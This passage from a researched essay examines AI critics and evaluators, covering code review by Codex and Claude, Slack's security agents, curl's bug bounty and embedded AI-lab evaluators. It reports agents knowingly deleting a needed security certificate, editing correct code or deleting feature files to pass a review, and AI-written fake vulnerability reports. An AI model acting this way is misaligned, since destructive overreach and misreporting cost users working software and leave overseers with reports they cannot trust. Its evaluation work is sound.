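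In one case, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The agent finds no replacement certificate and recognises that removing the current one would disable secure connections, but removes it anyway. Of the 14 models, MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it, while stronger ones often damaged the work after finding evidence that it was correct.

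Better evidence alone may not protect correct work, because an agent can find the evidence and still act against it. Mao and colleagues reduced the harm by 74% with a gate in the software around the agent. The gate used live signals from the benchmark, so it might work less well without them.

### A critic that misdirects a search

*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic can harm even a system that always keeps its best result so far, by wasting the system's remaining attempts.

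The task was to find a good method for predicting a category from a table of data. Each dataset had 96 possible pipelines, each combining a type of model, a way of preparing the data and a group of settings. The search tried one pipeline in each of eight rounds and returned the one with the best validation score. Without a critic, the search chose pipelines at random. With a critic, a language model read the earlier scores, commented on them and named the next pipeline.

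The same model call produced both the criticism and the choice, so removing the critic also removed the language model from the search. The experiment therefore compares guided search with random search and can't isolate the effect of the criticism.

Du and colleagues measured the results by AUC, the chance that the finished predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03, but on the Adult dataset AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even a perfect critic would have raised AUC by less than 0.01 on each dataset, because random search already found nearly the best pipeline. A critic in this experiment could therefore lower AUC much more than it could raise it.

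The critic's bad suggestions do little harm in this kind of search if they point in no particular direction, because they amount to random search and the system still keeps its best result. Du and colleagues found that replacing some or all of a good search method's choices with random ones lowered AUC by less than 0.005. Suggestions that keep pushing the search towards poor pipelines are worse, because each one uses up a round that might have found something better. In one search, the first round produced a strong pipeline, and in every later round the critic praised it while suggesting steadily worse alternatives.

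Du and colleagues describe the balance with a simple model. In each round, the critic is competent with probability q, and its choice is then as good as the best of m random picks. With probability β, it makes a choice that can't improve on the best result so far. Otherwise, it picks at random. An average round is therefore worth

qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β

random picks. The critic can help only if this is greater than 1, which means that

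q(m − 1) > β.

If q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3, the left side is 0.6, so the critic meets the condition, and eight rounds with it are worth 10.4 random picks on average. If only 1% of pipelines are excellent, a random pick finds one 1% of the time and a round with the critic about 1.3% of the time. But if half of them are excellent, a random pick succeeds 50% of the time and a round with the critic only 46.25%, because the advantage of the best of three picks over one is then too small to make up for the wasted rounds. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Du and colleagues did not estimate q, m or β for any real critic.

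The harm also depended on the setting. With 250 pipelines and 20 rounds, the harm on the Adult dataset disappeared. Newer or larger critics usually did less damage, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 still did worse than random search on five of six datasets. The same 8B critic made little difference on text classification and helped slightly with forecasting and document retrieval.

Asking the critic to reason step by step reduced the loss on Adult from 0.278 to 0.041 in one test, but results were still worse than random search on three of the four datasets. A simpler remedy was to choose the next pipeline at random whenever the latest suggestion failed to improve on the best result. Across six datasets, the unfiltered critic averaged 0.0054 AUC below random search, and this rule raised the average to 0.0005 above it. The rule did not guarantee that the system would at least match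 random search on every dataset.

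## Codex review and Slack's security agents: critics in daily use

People may ignore a critic that wastes their time. OpenAI designed the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, around this risk. The reviewer checks every change that OpenAI's own engineers propose, and in October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, uses a critic to check whether other AI agents have drawn sound conclusions while investigating security alerts.

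### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want Codex to comment on a possible bug only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. They value a comment at

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves 100 units, that checking the comment takes 10 units of the author's time, and that a false alarm does 20 units of further damage, for instance because the author "repairs" code that worked. If p is the chance that the comment is right, its value is

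100p − 10 − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 30,

which is positive when p is above 25%. The simpler reporting threshold, which leaves out the cost of checking, would be 17%.

The author has to check every comment, even the correct ones. A correct comment about a typo might save 5 units and take 10 to check, so it isn't worth making even if the reviewer is certain. Under the simpler threshold, a critic that is confident enough should report every real flaw, however small.

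Checking can also take longer than expected. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described comments that looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. If checking takes 60 units instead of 10, the threshold rises to 67%. A reviewer that makes its comments easy to check, for example by giving an input on which the program fails, can therefore report bugs it is less sure of.

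The formula describes a collaborative evaluator because it counts the author's time and the value of the repair. But Trębacz and colleagues present it as a goal. They don't publish values for the costs or say that they used the formula as the training reward.

### Why OpenAI accepted lower recall

OpenAI argues for restraint because people stop using a safeguard that is slow or noisy. Suppose one reviewer finds 60% of bugs but raises so many false alarms that programmers read only half of its comments. Another finds 45%, and programmers read 90% of its comments. Programmers learn about 30% of the bugs from the first reviewer and about 40% from the second. OpenAI accepted "modestly reduced recall" for this reason.

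Noise is a common problem with such tools. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that, for more than nine in ten of the review agents it studied on GitHub, less than 60% of the feedback was useful.

OpenAI limits what Codex reports through both training and instructions. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer reports only problems in the two most urgent classes, P0 and P1. A project can change this in its instruction file, AGENTS.md, for example by counting documentation typos as P1. In the prompt published in *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, OpenAI tells the model to flag only problems that the change introduced and that the author can act on.

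In the same guide, the model gives each comment a confidence score between 0 and 1. The sample code displays the score but posts every comment regardless, so the author still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

Giving a critic better information can reduce false alarms without lowering recall. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught many serious bugs when it saw only the proposed change, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

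### An over-sensitive checker for training

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated checks help to score its programs. Nobody has to read each objection, so a false alarm costs much less. If checking costs nothing and a false alarm costs 2 units instead of 20, the threshold in the example falls from 25% to about 2%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they tolerate false alarms. (CriticGPT also served training, but people had to read its comments.)

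A training-time checker can also have extra information about what the program is supposed to do. A reviewer deployed to users often lacks this information and has to guess whether an odd-looking line is a bug or intended.

Using one checker for both jobs could fail in both. An author model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate the people who use it. So false alarms in training do cause harm, but developers may notice it only later, in the code the author model writes.

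### What users did with the comments

As of December 2025, the reviewer commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

A change to the code suggests that somebody took the comment seriously, but it doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors often used Codex to make the change, and Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, found that coding agents asked to review changes without any defects usually edited the code anyway. When there was a defect, they sometimes removed it by deleting a file that belonged to the new feature. Claude Fable 5.1, working without outside feedback, removed features in 44 of 125 runs. Wynter's company sells a checker that did well in the same study, so it has an interest in this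 result.

A repair may also be incomplete. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that accepts −3 although it should accept only positive numbers. The programmer blocks negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. Alenezi simulated similar revision histories with small programs and tested a rule that treats a comment as settled once the commented line changes. The rule wrongly counted the flaw as fixed in 72.9% of the versions where it was still present. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real projects.

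Comments that lead to no change aren't necessarily wrong either. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions of AI comments that developers had left unresolved on GitHub. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional. The suggestion was incorrect in only 67. Most unresolved comments had no reply.

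The same study found that developers marked 54.8% of 2,267 Codex comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub Copilot. These rates don't show that Codex is the worst reviewer, because developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, and the resolved comments addressed different kinds of problems. About 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's more often suggested another approach or better documentation.

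All of these figures leave out missed flaws, because a missed flaw produces no comment to react to. A reviewer that finds 90 of 100 bugs and one that finds 9 of the same 100 could have the same share of positive reactions.

This matters especially for Codex because the same model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar response to comments on Codex's code and on human code as a sign that the reviewer remains effective, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of changes may differ. But a bug that the model can't recognise as either author or reviewer affects neither percentage.

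OpenAI's test on known bugs is more worrying. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of these bugs in human code than in Codex's, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing power. Even this test covers only bugs that people had already confirmed. OpenAI also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, which comes closer to measuring missed flaws. It gave no number, and better code-writing models could also explain the improvement.

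### Looking for missed flaws

Testing a reviewer on past failures is one way to count what it misses. The monitoring company Datadog reconstructed changes that had contributed to real incidents and had Codex review them. Engineers who had been responsible for the incidents judged whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that they would have in more than ten cases, or about 22%.

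These were difficult cases, since human reviewers had already approved every change. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have at the time. The account is a customer story on OpenAI's website, and the company doesn't report how many false alarms Codex raised on the same changes.

OpenAI's newer figures concern rules that teams write for their own projects, such as a ban on renaming a message that other programs rely on. In tests described in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026), Codex found 98% of the violations it was required to find with the rules and 58.3% without them. OpenAI also tested whether Codex left acceptable changes alone, but Srikanth gives no figure for this. Broad rules easily created noise in OpenAI's own repositories, so Srikanth advises writing a few narrow ones and stating what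 the code's author may safely do instead.

Anthropic takes a more expensive approach to false alarms. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then verify them before the author sees any findings. In March 2026 an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of internal changes with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure includes only the false alarms that engineers marked. If they marked only one in ten, the true rate could be close to 10%.

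In an outside test, Claude models missed many flaws when reviewing code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to the web framework Django. All the changes passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The researchers prompted the models to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

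Across three models and three effort settings, the reviewers rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (9%) but accepted wrong ones in 290 of 495 (59%). More effort helped Opus 5.5, which accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. However, the labels are debatable because the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Without those 32, the data no longer support the finding that more effort helps.

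A short review can also mean that little was checked. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three products' reviews of instruction files for coding agents. Codex found the smallest share of the problems that people had raised, and about a third of its reviews were brief dismissals that never discussed the instructions. The other two wrote longer reviews but still found less than 4% of those problems. Human comments are an imperfect standard here, too. According to the paper, Codex and Claude invented the claim that Java 25 is the latest version with long-term support, but Java 25 did receive that status in September 2025.

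A clean review can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a person working alone catches 40% of bugs and a reviewer catches 30%. If the person remains just as careful and their misses are independent, together they catch 58%. If the person stops looking, only the reviewer's 30% are caught. Trębacz reported that some people had already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way. The cost formula leaves this out because it only accounts for comments, and this harm comes from the reassurance people get when there are none.

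### Slack's director, experts and critic

Slack's security staff have to decide whether each alert from their detection software is a real threat. In May 2025 they had a prototype agent with a 300-word prompt. Sometimes it investigated very well, and sometimes it jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence helped only a little. As Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* explained in December 2025, the company got more predictable results by making this a separate task, and it gave the work to three kinds of agent:

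- The director decides what to ask and when to end the investigation.
- Four experts search for evidence about access, cloud systems, source code and known threats.
- The critic reviews the experts' findings, scores their credibility and puts the most credible ones on a timeline for the director.

The director first questions all four experts, then follows up with whichever one seems most useful. Slack uses cheap models for the experts, which read the most data. It uses a mid-priced model for the critic and an expensive one for the director.

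Slack calls the relationship between the critic and the experts "weakly adversarial" and expects it to reduce invented findings and inconsistent readings of the evidence. Slack doesn't define the term, but the critic seems to share the experts' goal, since it gains nothing by rejecting a finding. The critic also doesn't argue with the experts, because its review goes to the director.

The critic has good tools for finding fault. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, published in April 2026, explains that the critic can open any search an expert cites, inspect its settings and read the results. It can also see which tools each expert had. This lets it tell whether an expert misread its data or the director asked that expert an unsuitable question.

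### The exposed credential

Slack's main example began with an alert about a series of commands that can indicate a break-in but turned out to be part of legitimate monitoring. The agents also traced the programs that had led to those commands and found that one program had received a credential on its command line. Passing passwords and access keys this way is unsafe because other users may be able to see them or system logs may record them.

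According to the agents' report, an expert had judged that credentials were handled securely. The critic noticed the exposed credential while reviewing the expert's work, and the director shifted the investigation to that problem. Slack then referred it to the team that owned the service.

Here the critic found a flaw that the expert had missed, which is harder than rejecting an unsupported claim. Slack later instructed the critic to judge only the findings that the experts submit. This was meant to reduce hallucinations, but it might also make such discoveries less likely. The critic could still reject an expert's statement that the credentials were secure, but it would have less reason to mention the exposure if the expert had said nothing about credentials.

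### Scores for 170,000 findings

Slack's April 2026 post includes the scores for 170,000 findings.

| Critic's score | Label | Main criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, no contradictions | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One supporting source | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed evidence | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor evidence | 10.4% |
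| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | No evidence, or misread evidence | 15.4% |

The critic rated 25.8% of the findings, or about 44,000, below "plausible". Because these scores are the critic's own, they show how strict it was but not how accurate. A critic that marked findings down at random could have produced the same percentage, and the same is true of Refute-or-Promote's rejection rate.

Slack acknowledges that a review by another model might give "a false sense of assurance". Its remedies include using a stronger model for the critic than for the experts, and having the critic remove from the timeline any findings that don't fit the rest of the evidence. Slack argues that an invented finding can survive only if it fits better than the real observations it competes with.

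The timeline could also remove the wrong findings. If an intruder imitates routine maintenance, most of the evidence will fit that explanation, and the one detail that doesn't may be the most important. Slack partly guards against this by having the critic list up to three gaps or inconsistencies. But the critic builds the timeline from its own review, the previous timeline and the director's notes, without looking at the raw evidence again, so an error in the review can easily carry over into the timeline.

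The director's notes may also influence the experts, because every agent can read them. In one published example, a developer's software installation set off an overly broad detection rule. The director noted "Preliminary assessment: false positive" and then prepared another question for an expert. About five minutes later it recorded that all four experts agreed. They were right, but any expert who answered after the first note had already seen the director's opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments.

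Slack could measure the critic's accuracy by having security staff score a random sample of findings without seeing the critic's scores. The software company Elastic at least reports the accuracy of its own security agents' verdicts, which rose from 60% to 92% after the company gave the agents more context, including analysts' reasons for closing past cases.

### The user's attention and the soundness of an investigation

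A Codex comment interrupts a person, so OpenAI prefers that Codex not comment when a possible bug is unlikely or unimportant. Slack's critic reports to another agent, so a low score doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can keep a true finding off the timeline and lead the director to dismiss a real attack.

The cost of a false alarm therefore calls for a different kind of caution. Suppose that discarding a true finding costs 100 units and keeping a false one costs 20. If q is the chance that the finding is true, the critic should discard it only when

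100q < 20(1 − q),

or when q is below about 17%. The critic's scores aren't probabilities, so this doesn't give Slack a cutoff. But if a missed attack is much more costly than a wasted search, many findings that the critic calls speculative would be worth another question to an expert.

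## The curl bug bounty: cash for reported flaws

From April 2019 to January 2026, a bug bounty paid people who reported security flaws in curl if the flaws were confirmed. Codex's reviewer and Slack's critic get no such reward. curl is an open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, games consoles and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly published figures on the reports, including during the period when language models made false reports easy to write.

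### Who earned money, and who checked

Anyone could submit a report through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties. At the launch, Stenberg offered up to $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $2,000 for a critical one. The flaw had to be new and present in the latest release. The release requirement gave finders a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in unreleased code until the code shipped, a risk Stenberg noticed and accepted. The program paid nothing for repairs, so its finders were adversarial evaluators in the strict sense.

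By October 2024 a sponsor was paying the rewards, which had risen to about $2,500 for a medium-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. According to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), the sponsor also paid the curl project an amount equal to 20% of the reward for each flaw. The project therefore earned money by confirming flaws, but it still rejected most reports. Of the 477 it had received, 73 described security flaws, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither.

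Seven experienced maintainers checked the reports. They usually replied within an hour and took a median of 36 hours to establish that a report described a real security problem. They could dismiss most bad reports in a few minutes. The sender of a rejected report lost some reputation on HackerOne but no money.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes a December 2023 report of a nonexistent memory error in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English, proposed a fix, and came from a user with a decent reputation. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, repeatedly asked the user to explain it, and closed the report that afternoon.

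### More reports, but no more real flaws

The table combines figures Stenberg published at different times. "AI slop" is the maintainers' name for worthless reports written by a language model.

| Period | Reports | Identified as AI slop | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to end of 2023 | 415 | not reported | 15% |
| 2024 | 86 | 6 | almost 13% |
| 2025 | 181 | 28 by late November | below 5% |
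| Spring 2026, without a bounty | about twice the 2025 rate | practically none | 15–16% |

These percentages work out to about 11 real flaws in 2024 and at most 9 in 2025. The number of reports that did not describe a security flaw rose from about 75 to at least 172. The 2025 count of real flaws may be slightly low, because some good reports arrived by email instead of through HackerOne, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025. None of the twelve HackerOne reports that week described a confirmed flaw.

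Obvious slop accounts for only part of the increase. In his weekly email of 28 November 2025, Stenberg said his count was conservative and that he suspected other reporters had also relied on AI and reached wrong conclusions. When a reader pointed out that the trend remained without the likely slop, Stenberg (2025) replied that some people probably rewrote the AI's claims in their own words, though he had no way to test this.

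In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. That is at least 1.5 hours of work per report. At that minimum, the team spends 10 hours for each real flaw if 15% of reports are real, and 30 hours if 5% are. Some maintainers had only about three hours a week for curl.

### The price of a guess

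The bounty had worked for years with almost no penalty for a false report. The reporting threshold, c/(b + c), would have been close to zero all along, but it leaves out the cost of preparing a report. If that cost is k, a report pays when the chance p of confirmation satisfies

p ≥ (c + k)/(b + c).

Suppose a bounty pays $500 for a real flaw, a false report carries no penalty, and preparing a report takes $200 worth of work. Reporting is worthwhile only if the finder is at least 40% confident that the flaw is real. If a language model cuts the work to $5, the threshold falls to 1%. For a critical flaw, which could earn up to $10,000 by the end of the program, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Brockmeier reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026) that Stenberg blamed the $10,000 reward when he complained that "every report is labeled critical."

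The formula assumes that reporters can judge their own chances, but Stenberg thought many of them believed what the AI had told them. Someone who is wrongly 90% sure of a flaw will report it even if the threshold is 80%. A penalty is therefore much more likely to deter people who know they are guessing than people who are mistakenly confident.

### Reputation, bans, deposits and demonstrations

Losing reputation means little to someone who can open a new account, and bans failed for the same reason. In May 2025 Stenberg also began asking every reporter whether they had used AI (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Brockmeier, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used AI. Public shaming helped a little.

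Several people suggested that curl charge a deposit and return it if the flaw was real. In the $500 example, with $5 of work, a $100 deposit would raise the threshold from 1% to 17.5%, and a deposit equal to the reward would raise it to about 50%. Stenberg decided against charging because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

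A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a cheaper version, in which each report costs $10 and a confirmed flaw earns $20. If preparing the report takes no effort, someone who is 50% confident in the flaw would break even on average. But the most they can gain from a report is $10, too little to justify a week of searching. Reducing the penalty and reward in proportion leaves the confidence threshold unchanged but gives people less reason to search.

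Requiring a demonstration doesn't help if the reporter can fake it. In May 2025 curl received a report with a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The output was fake, and the report named a function that curl doesn't contain. A demonstration is useful when the checker can run it, as with the practical tests in Refute-or-Promote. Proposed changes to curl's code must pass about 200 automated jobs before a maintainer spends time on them, and Stenberg had no comparable trouble with slop there.

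### Real flaws found with AI

When Stenberg introduced the question about AI in May 2025, he wrote that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. That changed within months, when the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a long list of possible problems found with a set of AI-assisted tools. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison counted 49 completed code changes that mentioned the list, though most of the bugs were small.

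By October 2025 the maintainers had worked through 809 possible problems from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025, which comes to roughly 120 fixes. According to his email of 13 December 2025, all three security flaws then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools, but two of that week's six HackerOne reports were slop.

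The maintainers welcomed lists in which about 85% of the entries were wrong. One likely reason is that the entries were possible bugs, which the maintainers could check when they had time, whereas a claimed security flaw takes priority over other work. The people behind the tools also stayed to help. By October 2026 Aisle had found 35 published security flaws in curl, more than any other group or individual, and its employees had contributed several dozen code changes. Stenberg complained that many bounty hunters argued at length for their findings but rarely wrote a fix.

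### After the payments ended

Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on 26 January that the program would stop on 31 January 2026. It had uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000. In a new notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. The project instead asked people to report flaws through GitHub or by email, without payment.

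When Stenberg listed possible steps in August 2025, he suspected that removing the money wouldn't change much. Reports did fall in February, but he noted in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that the move to GitHub could explain the drop. GitHub also lacked features the team needed, such as private comments and a way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without payments, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*.

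The reports came back without the slop, and by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost all of them involved AI and that most were very good. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day. On one day that month it received 18, which Stenberg compared in an email of 18 May 2026 to two months' worth in 2024.

The reports improved, but the maintainers' workload did not shrink. At twice the 2025 rate, curl would receive about 360 reports a year. If 15% described real security flaws, more than 300 would not, compared with about 170 in 2025. The maintainers also have to fix each real flaw, work out when it entered the code and write a public advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that this work took up almost all his days and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

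The maintainers then tried to limit or share the work. They accepted no reports in July, which Stenberg called possibly the team's best decision in a long while. The backlog they feared did not arrive in August. In an email of 8 August 2026, Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw. curl's October release fixed 22 security flaws, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged that public reports give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw.

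### AI reports in late 2026

By November, curl had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026, almost as many as it had confirmed in the nearly seven years of the bounty. In September, an Anthropic employee found the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023 using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for flaws.

After curl joined the service, Anthropic sent it 45 claimed security flaws in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The scanner's precision was 11% for security flaws but 91% for problems of any kind.

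The reports included files for reproducing the problems, but reproducing a problem doesn't show that it matters. A program may misbehave under a combination of options that no user would ever choose. AI tools found many such combinations, and curl responded by raising its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. The change makes the 11% hard to compare with earlier figures, much as the share of upheld errors in medical notes depended on how strict the validator was.

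Stenberg thought the scanner's reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. curl wasn't paying for these claims, so this kind of exaggeration can happen without a bounty. He also found AI reports far too long. Slop had almost disappeared since the spring, though he mentioned one new case in an email of 14 August 2026.

### What the payments can explain

Other projects give reasons to doubt that money alone caused the flood. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties through HackerOne, but their report counts stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. At Stenberg's talk in February 2026, an audience member described a 600% increase in reports to a project that had never offered a bounty.

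Reporters also still have an incentive after payments end, because a published flaw brings public credit, which may help them find work. If that credit is worth $50 and a report takes $5 of effort, a report is worth submitting when its chance of being right is above 10%. That threshold is still low enough to encourage a lot of guessing.

The later increase also happened outside curl. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) found that reports of flaws in source code tripled in a year across its platform. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they saw the same trend.

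The curl project stopped paying for reports just as it changed platforms, and the tools improved greatly within weeks. Some people looking for quick money probably left, while companies with their own scanners and security staff became more important. Any of these changes could have returned the confirmed share to about 15%. The return to 15% shows that curl could receive many real reports without paying for them, but not that the payments had caused the false ones. Restoring the bounty for a few months on the same platform would be a better test of whether they had, but the maintainers have little reason to invite more reports.

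## Outside evaluators of AI laboratories: access, payment and the right to publish

Anyone could download curl's code and search it for flaws, and while the bounty ran, they earned money for any confirmed flaw, however unwelcome. But an AI company can keep its newest models, training data and internal records private, so organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour often need the company's permission to do their work. They could lose that permission if they write a harsh report.

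Suppose future access is worth A to an evaluator, a harsh report is worth v to its reputation, and publishing the report adds q to the chance of losing access. Publishing benefits the evaluator only if v > qA. If A is 100 and q is 10%, the evaluator is better off leaving out a finding worth less than 10. The evaluator risks losing access even when the finding is true, whereas the penalty c in the reporting threshold applies only to false alarms. But an evaluator known for discovering failures may also attract donors and press coverage with a dramatic finding, which gives it a reason to overstate weak evidence.

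### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on who pays the inspector took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to have their emissions audited and the results sent to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

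- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal.

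The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. If emissions followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. So the more honest reports changed what the factories did. Few of the experiments with AI critics have measured this kind of effect.

An auditor would have lost money by either exaggerating or understating a factory's emissions, so the accuracy bonus did not make the auditors adversarial evaluators.

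The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the same factories got all of them. Auditors might have become honest even if the factories had kept paying them, as long as engineers repeated some of the measurements. The bonus came a year after the other changes, so its effect can't be separated from that of the auditors' extra year of experience with the new system. Duflo and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for only ending the factories' payments to auditors, the change that AI evaluators have most often adopted.

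### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need fees from developers. But the companies give it large amounts of free model time, and much of its work depends on what they let it see.

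Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Under the announced terms, evaluators must hold no equity in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes, but it can require narrow redactions.

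METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

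METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week after the work ended, which suggests that Anthropic didn't delay it for long. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

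That is a plausible reason, since the study was about how to build AI quickly. But an outside reader can't tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an awkward fact, and must rely on METR to notice the difference. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

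For the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the company approved which non-public information could be disclosed, and METR then wrote the public version. Under the newer arrangement, the company has to object to a passage instead of approving it. That makes it easier to publish information the company cares little about, but it may make little difference to the most sensitive evidence.

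### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too. The agreements OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited. They are with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

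Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace.

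The table compares these terms with those in two of the other arrangements. The Apollo details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
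| What the developer can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | – | Conversations with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
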